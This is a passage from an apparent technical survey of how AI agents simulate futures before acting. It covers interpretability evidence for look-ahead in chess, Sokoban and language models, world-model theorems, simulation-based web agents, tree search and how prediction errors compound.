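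The network receives the current position but almost none of the game's history, so it can't tell when a move will draw the game by repeating a position for the third time. It can also fail to finish a winning game, because its training data scored every forced checkmate at 100%, regardless of length. The scores therefore don't favor faster checkmates, and the network may switch between winning plans without completing any. To fix this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were close to certain wins. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help from search, though only in positions that were already won. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which may be one reason it was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess.

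### Future moves inside a chess network

These results show that a network can play well without an external search, but it might still do something like a search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a 15-layer version of Leela's policy network. This version keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it unusually easy to see where the network stores information about a move.

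The team wanted chess puzzles that were hard to solve by general rules of thumb, so it started with 900,000 and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless the player has seen the rook move.

The main method was activation patching. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move was best, such as one with an extra piece. They then ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the network gave the right move a lower probability, the original activations must have carried information needed to find that move.

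The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the network's confidence in the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most influential square in each puzzle had less than a third of this effect on average, measured in log odds. The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this one connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%.

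The team also trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a fact from a network's activations. It identified the best third move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. The evidence that the network uses this information comes from patching, because a probe can only show that the information is present.

These findings are good evidence of lookahead in some positions, but they don't show how common it is. The puzzles were selected to require lookahead, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move. The experiments also followed one good line of play, so they don't show that the network compares several. A follow-up study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), reports that learned priors can override lookahead in a chess network, so the network may work out a future correctly and still play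 the move that is usually right.

### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed an agent's internal plan and observed what the agent did. The agent played the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which it had learned from reward alone, with no world model to consult. Its network processed each position three times before choosing a move.

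The researchers guessed that if the agent planned, it would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both depend on what the agent does later. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations for one square, predicted these facts far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

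The routes also changed as the agent computed. In some examples, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its decoded plans kept improving, as one would expect if it were searching.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the team built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's weights to the activations to mark the short route as never used and the start of the long route as the path to take. The agent solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long route, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% after random changes of the same size. Redirecting a box worked less often, succeeding 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4%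 to 32% for random changes.

This is probably the strongest evidence that training on reward alone can produce something like simulation. The arrows include predictions of how the agent will change the environment by moving boxes, and the agent acts on them. Still, most of the evidence that it evaluates its plans comes from individual examples. The network's design also suits the task, because its internal grid matches the board and the network can repeat its computation. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

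### Do language models choose words in advance?

The best-known evidence from a language model concerns rhyme. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. They broke down its activations into features, patterns that each tend to stand for one concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

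When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, even though the word often didn't rhyme. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, injecting "green" produced a line about a meadow. The planned word therefore affected the whole line, including how it began.

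Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behaviour in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. They argue that decoding a future word from a model isn't enough to show planning, since a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable without planning anything. They count it as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it so that the future word fits.

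In one test, models continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model can reliably write "an" instead of "a" only if it has already chosen the noun. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made the successful models worse at these cases, and strengthening those features corrected many failures in the mid-sized models.

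The same models did little planning in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words they wrote before the new rhyme didn't make it easier to reach. These models mostly seem to look back for the rhyme only as they approach the end of the second line.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found the same pattern in most of the larger models it tested. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But when Ma and Rui patched in activations from a different poem at that point, only Google's Gemma-3-27B often changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of completions. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept drawing on the last word of the first line. These patching tests used only five pairs of poems, so the 63%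 is a rough estimate, but the difference between the models is large. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also found that most open models up to about 30 billion parameters rely on that last word.

Planning a rhyme is also a limited kind of lookahead. The model picks an end point and works towards it without outside interference, because it writes every word itself. A robot deciding whether to open a window, by contrast, has to predict what the wind will do. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) studied a problem closer to the robot's, using probes on models as they wrote out their reasoning. It found that activations mainly supported the next step rather than the whole sequence of steps, though on simple tasks they might contain a rough idea of what was to come.

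All these models are much smaller or older than the best current ones, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size. They also suggest that training on reward may encourage planning. A model that learns from its own outputs has to deal with the consequences of a badly chosen word, such as "a" before a noun that needs "an", whereas in ordinary training on text the model always receives the correct earlier words.

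### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They also proved that an observer can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices, without examining its internals.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent must be able to reach any state from any other. The agent must always choose the same action for the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences. The depth n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success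 must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.5, for example, it must succeed at least half as often.

Suppose an observer wants to know the probability P that opening the window in the draughty kitchen scatters the papers, and that the robot can always restore the kitchen afterwards. The observer offers the robot a choice of two goals:

- open the window ten times and have the papers scatter at most r times
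- open the window ten times and have them scatter more than r times

The robot's actions reveal which goal it pursues, and so which outcome it treats as more likely. If P is 0.8, the papers will scatter more than seven times with probability 68%, so a perfect robot pursues the second goal when r = 7. When r = 8, the first goal has a 62% chance, so the robot switches to it. An observer who tests every r from 0 to 10 will see the switch at 8 and can infer that P lies between about 0.74 and 0.84. Longer sequences of trials narrow the range.

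An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, but the error has a limit. If P̂ is the observer's estimate, then for any n greater than 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.8 and a robot succeeds only half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5), the estimate may be off by up to 0.25 with goals of depth 11, but by at most √(0.32 / 50) = 0.08 with goals of depth 101. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it can pursue long goals.

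The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the limit at depth 101 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the robot could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one with limited goals, doesn't need to learn every unlikely transition.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. If the robot only has to clear the smoke with its next action, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would open the window whether that had a 90% chance of working and the alternative 20%, or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow down the transition probabilities at all from the choices of such an agent, even when those choices are perfect. Longer goals are different because the robot has to compare chains of uncertain steps.

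The team tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state. The extended theorem also requires less generality from the agent.

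### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a reason for caution about what networks learn. They trained a network to predict each planet's next position, using 10 million simulated records of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

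The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which was used to generate the data. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formulas they found did not resemble Newton's law and differed with each new sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

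The team also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They repeatedly train a network on small sets of made-up data that depend only on the true state of the world, then check what it predicts for new cases. A network that represents the state should make the same predictions for two histories that lead to the same state, and usually different predictions if the states differ. The orbit network did poorly.

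Networks trained on the board game Othello did poorly too, even though the move they ranked highest was legal about 90% of the time. They tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves. Information about legal moves was enough for their training task, but not for new questions such as which player held more of the edge. The same problem could affect planning, because two situations may call for the same next action but lead to very different results later. Vafa had earlier found a similar gap in a network trained on taxi routes.

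These results don't contradict the theorem, because the orbit network didn't choose actions or pursue long goals. It was an excellent world model in the sense used here, since it predicted the next observation accurately, but it lacked a general rule that it could apply to a new kind of question. The main argument for simulation requires a world model to combine what it has learned in unfamiliar situations, and accurate predictions on familiar tasks don't guarantee that it can.

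### A recoverable model may not be one the agent uses

Developers now cite the theorem as a reason to build world models. Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to simulate websites, terminals and other environments, and interprets the theorem as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. It also argues that an agent that can predict how the environment will respond to an action before taking it can in principle do at least as well as one that can't.

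The theorem supports the first of these claims only in a narrow sense. It shows that a competent agent's policy encodes information about the environment, but Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. A robot could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best action for every history and goal. It would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its choices, but the robot would never predict anything. Amortised planning resembles such a table, except that a network can also generalise to cases it hasn't met.

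The theorem implies that successful training of any kind must teach the agent how its environment behaves. It doesn't show that the agent needs a separate world model, or that training without one will fail. Bush and colleagues note that agents of the type they studied outperform MuZero in Sokoban, although MuZero searches with a learned world model and these agents have no explicit one.

To find out whether an agent uses its predictions, researchers have to change a prediction and see whether the action changes. Bush and colleagues did this with routes in Sokoban. Ma and Rui's results show why this test is necessary. Most of their models carried information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there. In a comparable test on the kitchen robot, researchers would alter its internal prediction that the papers will scatter, leave its perception of the draught unchanged, and check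 whether it still chose the fan.

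## How does an agent simulate a future before it acts?

Predictions inside a network are hard to find and alter, so many developers have the agent write out its predictions as a separate step. A program can then compare them before the agent acts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes how many of these agents propose several actions, simulate the result of each, and score the results.

### The loop in one web task

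WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, is an agent that operates a web browser. In one example it is looking for a disk on a shopping site. It goes through five steps:

1. A language model reads the task and a screenshot of the page, proposes several actions and drops any that look unnecessary. Here it keeps three: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box.
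2. For each action, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change. In this example it looks two steps ahead, so it also imagines a follow-up action on each predicted page and the result of that.
3. A language model rates each simulated future as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages the ratings over several simulations of the same action, and "Electronics" comes out highest at 0.8.
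4. The agent clicks "Electronics".
5. It observes the page that actually loads and starts again from there.

The agent can estimate an action's expected value by averaging the results of several simulations. It may simulate many steps, but it takes only the first one and then observes the real result, so a wrong prediction can cause at most one bad action before the agent plans again. Control engineers call this kind of loop model predictive control.

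The predictions can come from three sources. The language model that proposes the actions can also predict their results (self-simulation). Developers can train a separate model on records of what past actions led to. Or a language model can write a program that computes the next state, which the agent runs whenever it needs a prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this last approach as building a simulation of the world, whereas in the other language-model methods the model itself simulates the world.

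### How many model calls the loop takes

An agent that acts from knowledge alone calls its language model once per action. Suppose a simulating agent uses one call to propose k candidate actions, one to predict the outcome of each action and one to score each final outcome. Looking one step ahead then takes 1 + 2k calls, or 7 calls for three candidates.

The cost of looking further ahead depends on whether the simulated futures branch. If the agent considers k new actions at every predicted state, to a depth of d steps, it needs:

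(1 + k + … + kᵈ⁻¹) proposals + (k + k² + … + kᵈ) predictions + kᵈ scores

If it follows each candidate with a single rollout, imagining one action at each later step, it needs only 1 + 2kd calls.

| Candidates (k) | Depth (d) | Calls with full branching | Calls with one rollout per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 25 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 79 | 19 |
| 10 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,221 | 61 |

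The agent makes all these calls to choose one action, and repeats them at every step of the task. Real agents often need more calls, because they repeat individual calls to reduce noise. SiRA, a web agent that Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025) first presented under another name in *SimuRA*, looks only one step ahead. But it generates 20 proposals, merges equivalent ones, predicts the outcome of each distinct action and scores each outcome 20 times. If five distinct actions remain, it generates 20 + 5 + 100 = 125 texts to choose one action.

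WebDreamer took between 179 and 234 seconds per task on three test websites, compared with 68 to 88 seconds for an agent that used the same language model without simulating. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) adds a component that regulates the simulation, so the agent doesn't have to spend the full simulation time at every step.

### Searching a tree with one language model

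Using one language model as both planner and simulator goes back to RAP (Reasoning via Planning), which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. In Blocksworld, RAP uses one prompt to get the probability the model assigns to each move, and another to have the model describe what the move would change.

Full branching quickly becomes too expensive, so RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its simulations on the moves that look best so far. Each node of the tree is a predicted state and each branch is an action. One iteration has four phases:

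1. Selection: the program starts from the present state and follows promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds several possible actions there, and the language model predicts the state that each would lead to.
3. Simulation: it continues with a rollout, taking the action with the best quick score at each step, until the plan reaches the goal or a length limit.
4. Back-propagation: it passes the rewards back along the path and updates Q, the estimated future reward, for every action on it.

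In the selection phase, the program follows this rule at each state s:

choose the action a with the highest Q(s, a) + w × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

N(s) is how many times the search has visited state s, and N(s, a) is how many times it has visited the state that action a leads to. The square root is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and the weight w sets how much this counts.

The three-block task, in which C starts on top of A, shows why a search needs this second term. Picking up B and stacking it on C looks good because it immediately achieves half the goal, but it buries A under two blocks. Suppose that after ten visits the search has tried picking up B seven times, with an average value of 0.6, and unstacking C three times, with an average of 0.5. With w = 1, picking up B scores 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and unstacking C scores 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38. The search therefore returns to unstacking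 C, the correct first move. Hao and colleagues describe a case in which RAP made a similar mistake in its first iterations and then found another path.

The test of RAP used 201 Blocksworld tasks and Meta's LLaMA-33B. The baseline was the same model writing a plan step by step after seeing four solved examples.

| Method | 2-step tasks | 4-step tasks | 6-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17% | 2% | 0% |
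| LLaMA-33B, best of ten plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

The second row counts a task as solved if any of the ten plans worked, so making more attempts does not by itself explain RAP's success. But RAP also considered only moves that the rules allowed in the predicted state, and it gave extra reward for each goal condition that state met. The baseline did neither, so the gain comes from the whole method and not only from prediction.

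The gain was much smaller on grade-school maths problems, where an action is a sub-question and there are no legal moves to list. RAP with ten iterations solved 48.6% of them. The same model solved 29.4% with a single chain of thought, and 46.8% by taking the most common answer from ten chains. Most of RAP's improvement over a single chain could therefore have come from sampling more answers.

### Why web agents imagine actions instead of trying them

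A web agent could skip the simulation and search the real site by clicking a link, looking at the result and going back if it was bad. Koh and colleagues built an agent that does this on a test website. To go back, their program resets the site and repeats the clicks that led to the earlier page. Nobody can reset a real shop this way. The back button doesn't undo submitting an order, creating an account or changing a privacy setting, so an agent can't try these actions without real consequences.

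Online-Mind2Web tests agents on real websites, where this kind of search isn't practical. On 100 of its tasks, WebDreamer with OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 26.0% for a reactive agent that chose each action from the current page without simulation or search. The 11-task difference could be partly chance, and the automatic judge agreed with human judges only 85% of the time. But WebDreamer also beat the reactive agent on two other benchmarks, VisualWebArena (23.6% against 17.6%) and Mind2Web-Live (25.0% against 20.2%).

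VisualWebArena runs on copies of websites that researchers can reset, so Gu and colleagues could also compare imagined exploration with real exploration. The agent that searched by clicking completed 26.2% of tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer, but took 749 to 972 seconds per task, four to five times as long.

WebDreamer worked best when it simulated one step ahead. With two or three steps, it still beat the reactive agent, but by a smaller margin. The language model tended to propose helpful next clicks that the predicted page did not offer, so every candidate action seemed to lead to a good outcome and the scores no longer distinguished better actions from worse ones. The main results therefore come from one-step simulations.

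SiRA is also designed to limit detail. It summarises the page in a few sentences and simulates broad actions such as "refine search to direct flights". After it chooses one, another model call turns that action into a particular click. Deng and colleagues tested it on live websites with 90 questions, each of which required finding a flight that met three to eight conditions.

| Agent | Correct answers |
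|---|---|
| BrowsingAgent, an existing open-source web agent | 0% |
| SiRA without simulation, taking the first proposed action | 14.4% |
| SiRA with simulation | 32.2% |

The rise from 0% to 32.2% is weak evidence about the effect of simulation, because 93% of BrowsingAgent's runs ended in action errors, and SiRA's other components removed nearly all of these. Comparing SiRA with and without simulation is more informative. It answered 13 questions correctly without simulation and 29 with it, and the share of runs that ended because the agent kept repeating an action fell from 44% to 19%. The advantage was smaller on other tasks. With simulation, SiRA improved from 20.2% to 29.8% on questions that required several websites, and *SiRA*, the team's project page, reports an improvement from 19% to 23% on 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites.

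Even the two versions of SiRA differ in more than simulation, because one picks the best of 20 proposals and the other takes the first. A fairer control would let the agent choose among the same proposals without seeing any predictions. Gu and colleagues ran such a control on shopping tasks. It did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than WebDreamer, which suggests that the simulation step matters. A stricter control would replace the predictions with uninformative text.

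The SiRA team also tried reasoning models as planners without the simulator. On the flight questions, OpenAI's o1 scored 1.1% and o3-mini scored 3.3%. The team concluded on its project page that more internal reasoning is no substitute for explicit simulation, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two early reasoning models. The full system's results also depended on the model it used, and it did worse on the multi-website questions with newer releases of GPT-4o. Recent models write out much longer and more accurate simulations in their chain of thought, so the gap between internal reasoning and explicit simulation could be very different now.

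### Putting remembered facts into the simulation

A prompted language model has no information about how a particular environment behaved last time unless the prompt includes it. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2026) describes LWM-Planner, which supplies this information.

After each attempt at a task, the language model reviews what happened and extracts short facts that matter for success. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice with hidden dangers, one such fact would be the location of a hole. A filter checks whether each fact is consistent with the agent's experience. On the next attempt, the agent adds the accepted facts to the three prompts it uses to propose actions, predict their results and estimate how good those results are. It then looks ahead to a fixed depth. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent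 learns about the environment is in readable text.

Holt and colleagues tested this on versions of FrozenLake, CrafterMini (a small survival game) and ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). LWM-Planner earned more total reward than three kinds of baseline: ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions; Reflexion, which also keeps notes about past failures; and agents that searched without the stored facts. The comparison with search alone is the most informative, because more searching doesn't give a simulator the locations of the holes in a particular FrozenLake map.

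A related agent learns general rules instead of single facts. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) gave a small language model a list of possible actions in Minesweeper, FrozenLake and Sokoban, but not the rules. The model wrote its own rulebook, revised it after every few games, and used it to predict the result of each action one step ahead. It reached a 54% success rate in Minesweeper, compared with 26% for an untrained copy that had the true rules. The researchers also trained the model's weights on wins and losses, so the rulebook doesn't explain all of the improvement. But a version without the rulebook hardly improved during training.

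### Training a separate model to predict

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested how much an agent would gain from seeing the outcome of each action before choosing one. They gave language models 100 situations from WebArena, each with ten possible actions, one of which a person had marked as correct. GPT-4o picked the correct action 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the page that each action actually led to.

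The agent they built, WMA (for "world-model-augmented"), has to make do with predictions. A language model proposes several actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and a value model scores the results. To find out what the predictions contributed, the team ran four versions on 200 WebArena tasks, all with GPT-4o-mini proposing the actions:

| What the value model saw | Tasks completed |
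|---|---|
| The current page and the action, with no prediction | 18.0% |
| A prediction from GPT-4o-mini, prompted with two examples | 17.5% |
| A prediction from a trained model, describing the whole next page | 14.5% |
| A prediction from a trained model, describing only the changes | 22.0% |

Agents did no better with prompted predictions than with none, although seeing true outcomes had raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 20 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first measures whole tasks completed, the second measures single choices that were right, and the models differ. Still, the contrast suggests that the agents could use knowledge of outcomes well but could not predict outcomes well enough. When Chae and colleagues asked models to pick the true next page out of two, the models were right only about 55% of the time.

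To train a better predictor, the team collected about 14,000 steps of an agent using the websites. Most of a web page stays the same after a click, so a model trained to reproduce the entire next page would mostly learn to copy. The team therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, to predict a short description of what changed. To create these descriptions, a program matched the elements of the pages before and after each action and listed which ones had been added, deleted or updated, and a language model then summarized the list.

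The four-point gain in the table amounts to only eight tasks, but the agent also outperformed the same policy without a world model on the full benchmark of 812 tasks. Success rose from 12.8% to 16.6% with GPT-4o and from 9.4% to 13.5% with GPT-4o-mini. The improvement depended heavily on the site. With GPT-4o-mini, success nearly doubled on map tasks (from 11.6% to 22.3%) but hardly changed on shopping tasks (from 18.8% to 19.3%), perhaps because a shop's search results are too varied to predict easily.

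Comparing several futures also mattered. When the agent simulated only its preferred action and could then revise it, success on the map tasks rose to just 13.4%.

WebDreamer's results help explain why prompted predictions worked for one team and not the other. GPT-4o's predictions improved success on all three benchmarks. With predictions from Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, the agent did slightly worse than the reactive baseline on two of them. Gu and colleagues then trained this small model on 3.1 million random web actions, with descriptions of what each changed. The resulting model, Dreamer-7B, came within two points of GPT-4o on every benchmark. So a prompted model may be good enough if it is strong, while a weaker one needs training on how websites respond.

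A separate predictor is also useful when the observations aren't text. In *Model-Based Imaginative Planning for Embodied Agents*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and added a small world model that turns camera images into a list of objects and their states. For each action the language model suggests, the world model samples several possible futures, because much of the room may be out of view. The language model then reconsiders its choice. In ALFWorld's visual household tasks, this method did better than fine-tuning and other ways of using more computation on each decision.

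### Playing from the policy or searching with the same network

Board games allow a cleaner comparison between acting from a policy and searching a simulator, because the same network can do both. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network on text records of games. Given a chess position, it can list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning after each one, and write out the position that a move leads to, so it serves as a policy, a value function and a world model.

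In the baseline, this network played without search and chose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. In the other condition, a program ran Monte Carlo tree search over positions that the network predicted, without a chess engine to supply the rules. If the network produced badly formed output, the program ruled out that branch.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating |
|---|---|
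| None (baseline) | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

The baseline had learned its win estimates from Stockfish, as had the network of Ruoss and colleagues, which scored almost the same in this tournament. Searching when choosing a move still added 286 points to its rating. The absolute ratings are approximate because the scale is anchored to a speed of play that the searching versions could not have matched. In Connect Four, 100 simulations added 244 points. In Hex, they added 171, but a game engine had to track the board because the network's training had not prepared it to do so.

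The team also trained the network to search without an outside program. They converted search trees into text, listing moves, resulting positions and values in order, and trained the network to write such a tree before giving its answer. In one position, the network's first choice was a quiet move to d6. It then wrote out the lines that followed from its top three moves and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It played better as the trees got wider and deeper. This chain of thought is a simulation because the training text consisted of actual search. This method needs a reliable engine to produce the examples, and few tasks outside games have one.

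### Writing the simulator as a program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write a game simulator. Given a game's rules in ordinary language and records of a few games played with random moves, the model writes a Python program with functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state, detect the end of the game and return the scores. Tests then check whether the program reproduces the result of every step in the recorded games. The model receives any errors and revises the program until the program passes every test or the attempts run out.

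Monte Carlo tree search then uses the program to choose moves. For card games and others with hidden information, the language model also writes a function that estimates hidden states consistent with what the player has seen. The model can also write functions that estimate how good a position is, and the team runs a tournament to pick the best one.

In the baseline, Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each move directly. The search agent matched or beat it in nine of ten games. Four of the games were invented for the study, so the models could not have learned them in training. As in RAP, part of the advantage may come from avoiding illegal moves, which direct play often produced and a correct program rules out.

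With this approach, the language model does its work once, before the game starts, and each simulated step afterwards takes only a moment of ordinary computing. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family and 200 to 600 simulations per move, and spent about two dollars on model calls across all experiments. In Connect Four, the search agent won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves directly.

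But a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Aguilar Martín took a small war game and added a tiebreak rule that decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent players. If the tests come from N random games, the chance that none of them involves the rule is 0.975ᴺ, which is 60% for 20 games and 8% for 100. An agent whose program lacked the rule correctly predicted more than 98% of the states in its own searches, yet it scored only 40% against an opponent with the full rules, where an even match would give about 50%. The language model accurately translated the rules in its prompt into code, but it never inferred the missing rule from example games, even when it was shown more of them.

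## How accurate are the simulated futures?

In a rollout, an early mistake carries over into every prediction that follows. If each step is right with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then all T steps are right with probability pᵀ:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps all right | 10 steps all right | 20 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
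| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The formula can be too pessimistic, because a rollout with a small mistake may still rank the candidate actions correctly. It can also be too optimistic. After one mistake, the simulator may be predicting from a state unlike anything in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

### How prediction errors affect value estimates

The simulation lemma, a more general result from reinforcement learning, bounds how far a faulty world model can distort the estimated value of a policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002.

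Suppose the agent earns a reward between 0 and R at each step, and a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The discount factor γ is below 1, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is known as the effective horizon. With γ = 0.95, it is 20 steps. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action, and let ε_R be the largest error in its predicted rewards. If V is the policy's true value and V̂ is its value in the model, then:

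|V̂ − V| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γεR / (1 − γ)²

Errors about rewards grow in proportion to the horizon, but errors about the next state grow with its square, because a wrong state affects every later reward. With a discount factor γ = 0.95, a maximum reward R = 1 and no error in the rewards, values lie between 0 and 20. If the next-state error ε is 0.01, the estimate may be off by 3.8. If ε is 0.05, it may be off by 19, which is almost the whole range, so the lemma guarantees practically nothing.

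Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, shows that the usual bounds are much looser than necessary when γ is close to 1. A tighter bound comes from counting compounding errors directly. The real and simulated runs can stay together for t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, and once they separate they can differ by at most R per step. Adding this up replaces the second term with:

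γεR / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε)))

In the example, the maximum error falls from 3.8 to 3.2 when ε is 0.01, and from 19 to 9.7 when ε is 0.05.

An agent that plans also has to choose between policies, and the simulator's errors in valuing them can add up. If the largest possible error for any policy is G, the simulator may underestimate the best policy by G and overestimate a worse one by G. An agent that trusts the simulator can therefore lose up to 2G by choosing the worse policy. The proofs in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) also use this step.

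The lemma assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that ε covers the worst-case error. A test score can't establish ε, because a simulator that is right in 99% of tested steps may still be completely wrong about one rare action, which would make ε 1. The survey describes a second version of the lemma that uses average error instead, but adds a penalty for how much the policy being evaluated differs from the one that collected the training data.

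### Language models as text simulators

Accuracy was poor in early tests. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the next state of a small text game from its complete current state and an action, using 31 games about everyday and scientific tasks. When something in the state should have changed, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. The paper calculated that, at that rate, fewer than 1% of ten-step rollouts would be entirely right, but it did not run the rollouts.

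GPT-4 predicted up to 77.1% of the direct effects of an action, such as water running when a tap is turned on, but only 49.7% of the changes that followed without further action, such as the water filling a cup in the sink. Its mistakes were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. On a sample from five games where GPT-4 did especially badly, four of the researchers averaged 80% and GPT-4 scored 49%.

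Training on records of an environment makes a large difference. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected tens of thousands of GPT-4o's attempts at tasks in each of four environments: household chores (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). They added 160,000 examples of calls to software tools from StableToolBench. They trained small models on these records to predict the environment's next response, and counted a prediction as right only if it matched the real response exactly.

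| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
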